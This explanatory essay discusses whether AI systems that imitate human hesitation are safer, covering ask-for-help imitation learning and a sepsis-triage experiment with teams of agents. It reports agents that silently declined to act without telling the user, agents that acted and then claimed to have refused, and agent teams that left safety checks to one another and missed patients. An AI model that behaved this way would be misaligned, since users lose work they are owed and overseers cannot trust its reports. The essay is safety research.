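An imitator that pauses, keeps things as they are and consults someone gives people time to notice a mistake before it becomes permanent. That time is most useful when nobody has faced the decision before, because there is no record of how it usually turns out. If the system does copy human habits, developers also know roughly what to expect from it, because they are familiar with how people hesitate.

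In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter make a broader argument of this kind, concluding that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. The intuition is that a system that acts as people would is unlikely to do what people would almost never do. They reply to six opposing arguments, two from Eliezer Yudkowsky and one each from Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Most of these describe how part of an advanced imitator could start to pursue its own goals.

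That dispute is mainly about whether a system trained to imitate people would keep imitating them, so it doesn't settle whether copied hesitation is useful. A more relevant objection is that no record exists of what a person would do with the power to dominate everyone else, so an imitator with that power would have no human restraint to copy.

Some evidence suggests that holding back makes agents safer. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Bonagiri and colleagues found in 2025 that telling agents to quit when uncertain made them substantially safer and hardly less helpful. But their instructions stated the reason to stop, whereas an AI imitating humans would have to learn it from examples.

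### The case against it

Inaction is sometimes the more harmful choice, as when a parent refuses a vaccine that is safer than the flu. An AI with the same caution would multiply the harm, because thousands of copies of the model would hesitate over the same kind of patient, while one hesitant doctor delays only a few.

An AI may also copy a person's pause without the reason for it. The robot arms that never left their starting position had learned from an operator who was only slow to begin. In a new situation, such a system might wait when a person would see no reason to, and might also fail to stop when a person would.

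People who put off a decision usually go on thinking about it or ask someone. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, agents that should have held back took no critical action in 17.8 percent of runs, without explaining that they were declining or asking what to do. For Kimi K2.5, the figure was 37.6 percent. A user who gets no explanation may not realize there is a decision to make. In another 2.6 percent of runs, the agent acted and then claimed to have refused.

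Even a clear question helps only if the answer is good. The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* gave answers that conflicted with the task 9 percent of the time. Agents that received such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

### What decides whether a pause is safer

Both sides are right about some situations, and a simple calculation shows what separates them. Suppose acting is a mistake with probability $p$, which causes a loss $H$ that nobody can undo. Otherwise acting brings a gain $B$ over doing nothing. A pause costs $c$ in delay, and with probability $r$ someone able to decide answers in time and gets it right. If nobody answers, the system goes on doing nothing. Acting at once is worth $(1-p)B - pH$ and pausing is worth $r(1-p)B - c$, so pausing is better when

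$$pH > c + (1-r)(1-p)B.$$

Pausing is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm caused by the delay plus the benefit lost when nobody answers the AI's request for guidance. Copied caution helps when the act is hard to reverse, there is time to spare, doing nothing is harmless, and someone competent is available. Most current agent actions don't meet the first condition, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of its models' actions through its public interface are irreversible.

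In an example from Liu and colleagues, a traveler asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that no such seat exists, losing the original flight would cost $500, the change is worth $30 to the traveler, and a short delay costs $5. Pausing to ask before canceling prevents an expected loss of $100. It costs $5 if the traveler answers and $29 if nobody does, because the traveler then also misses an 80 percent chance of getting the $30 benefit. The agent should therefore pause even with no one to ask. It could also look for a seat before canceling. In one such task with contradictory rebooking instructions, seven of the 17 models canceled the flight before noticing the problem.

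*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which waiting is dangerous. In its test set of 100 synthetic hospital records, 28 patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. If a system knows only these figures, treating a patient is unnecessary 72 percent of the time and wastes $3,500 each time. Waiting therefore saves an average of only $2,520 per patient in unnecessary treatment, while a missed case is fatal.

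Even if a doctor answers in time in 99 percent of cases and the delay does no harm in those cases, pausing still leaves 0.28 percent of patients to die untreated. Pausing is better only if a life is valued at less than about $900,000. A system that had learned to wait whenever a decision was serious would get this decision badly wrong.

These cases include numbers that an unprecedented situation wouldn't have. In such a situation, people may not know how likely an action is to be a mistake, but they can often tell whether the current state is already causing harm and whether anyone is available to answer questions. Useful caution would have to respond to those facts, but records of human choices often omit them.

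### Agents that leave problems to each other

The sepsis task was part of an experiment on teams. Srinivasan and colleagues asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which patients to treat. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose what to give up.

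The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points (about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28) for Mythos Preview, the most capable Anthropic model in the study. It was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 for the two less capable models.

The researchers attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to the others. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real records, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models and shrank to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviors. However, the language model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviors consistently helped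 explain the gap for only one model, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

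An earlier study, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), found that teams served business goals better than single agents did but were less aligned. Neither study shows that the agents learned this from people. Human bystanders also leave emergencies to each other, but the programmers had each been given one part of the job, and models learn to stick to their instructions. Either way, an agent that holds back so that someone else can decide makes things safer only if the other party knows the decision is theirs.

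### Imitators that ask

Developers could build in a rule for when to ask, instead of hoping that a system picks up useful hesitation from its data. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that considers many possible models of the person it copies. It ranks the models by how probable they are given what the person has done so far, then keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.

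For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it. Whatever probability is left over goes to asking the demonstrator:

$$P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a \min_m m(a),$$

where $m(a)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to action $a$. With two remaining models, it might look like this:

| | Act | Wait | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the person | 70% | 30% | – |
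| Second model of the person | 20% | 80% | – |
| Imitator | 20% | 30% | 50% |

This rule helps when models make the same predictions for every recorded decision but different predictions for a new one. Ordinary imitation has no way to choose between them. If one remaining model predicts with certainty that the person would wait and another predicts with certainty that the person would act, the imitator will always ask.

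Cohen and colleagues prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. They also prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator less and less often over time. In a simulation, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client left. The proof doesn't guarantee a result this good, because with the simulation's settings its upper limit on the number of requests exceeds $10^{42}$.

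The guarantees also depend on demanding assumptions. The models the imitator considers must include the true description of the demonstrator, which the researchers admit is often unrealistic. Developers have to choose $\alpha$ well without knowing that description's prior probability. The world must respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The demonstrator must also always be available to answer, and a patient with sepsis may not have time to wait for that answer.

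The rule also doesn't correct human mistakes. If all the remaining models predict that the person would wait, the imitator waits without asking, even if the person would wait because of omission bias. When it does ask about an unprecedented decision, the person answering hasn't faced that decision before either.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to systems trained with rewards. Developers commonly keep such a system close to a model that predicts what a trusted person would do, but the paper shows that this restraint can fail. A predictor can't rule out every unlikely action in a new situation, so it blocks only actions it can determine the person would never take, while the imitator that asks for help also blocks actions the person might never take. However, people may have to keep supervising that imitator, and the exact method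 takes too much computing to use without approximations.

How long people would have to supervise the system depends on how well it can learn from their answers. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that when some mistakes are irreparable, a learner must in general either keep asking its mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior is learnable, the questions can become rare. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to systems that also pursue a reward, provided that what they learn in one situation carries over to similar ones. An unprecedented situation may not resemble anything the mentor has handled, in which case the system would still have to ask.
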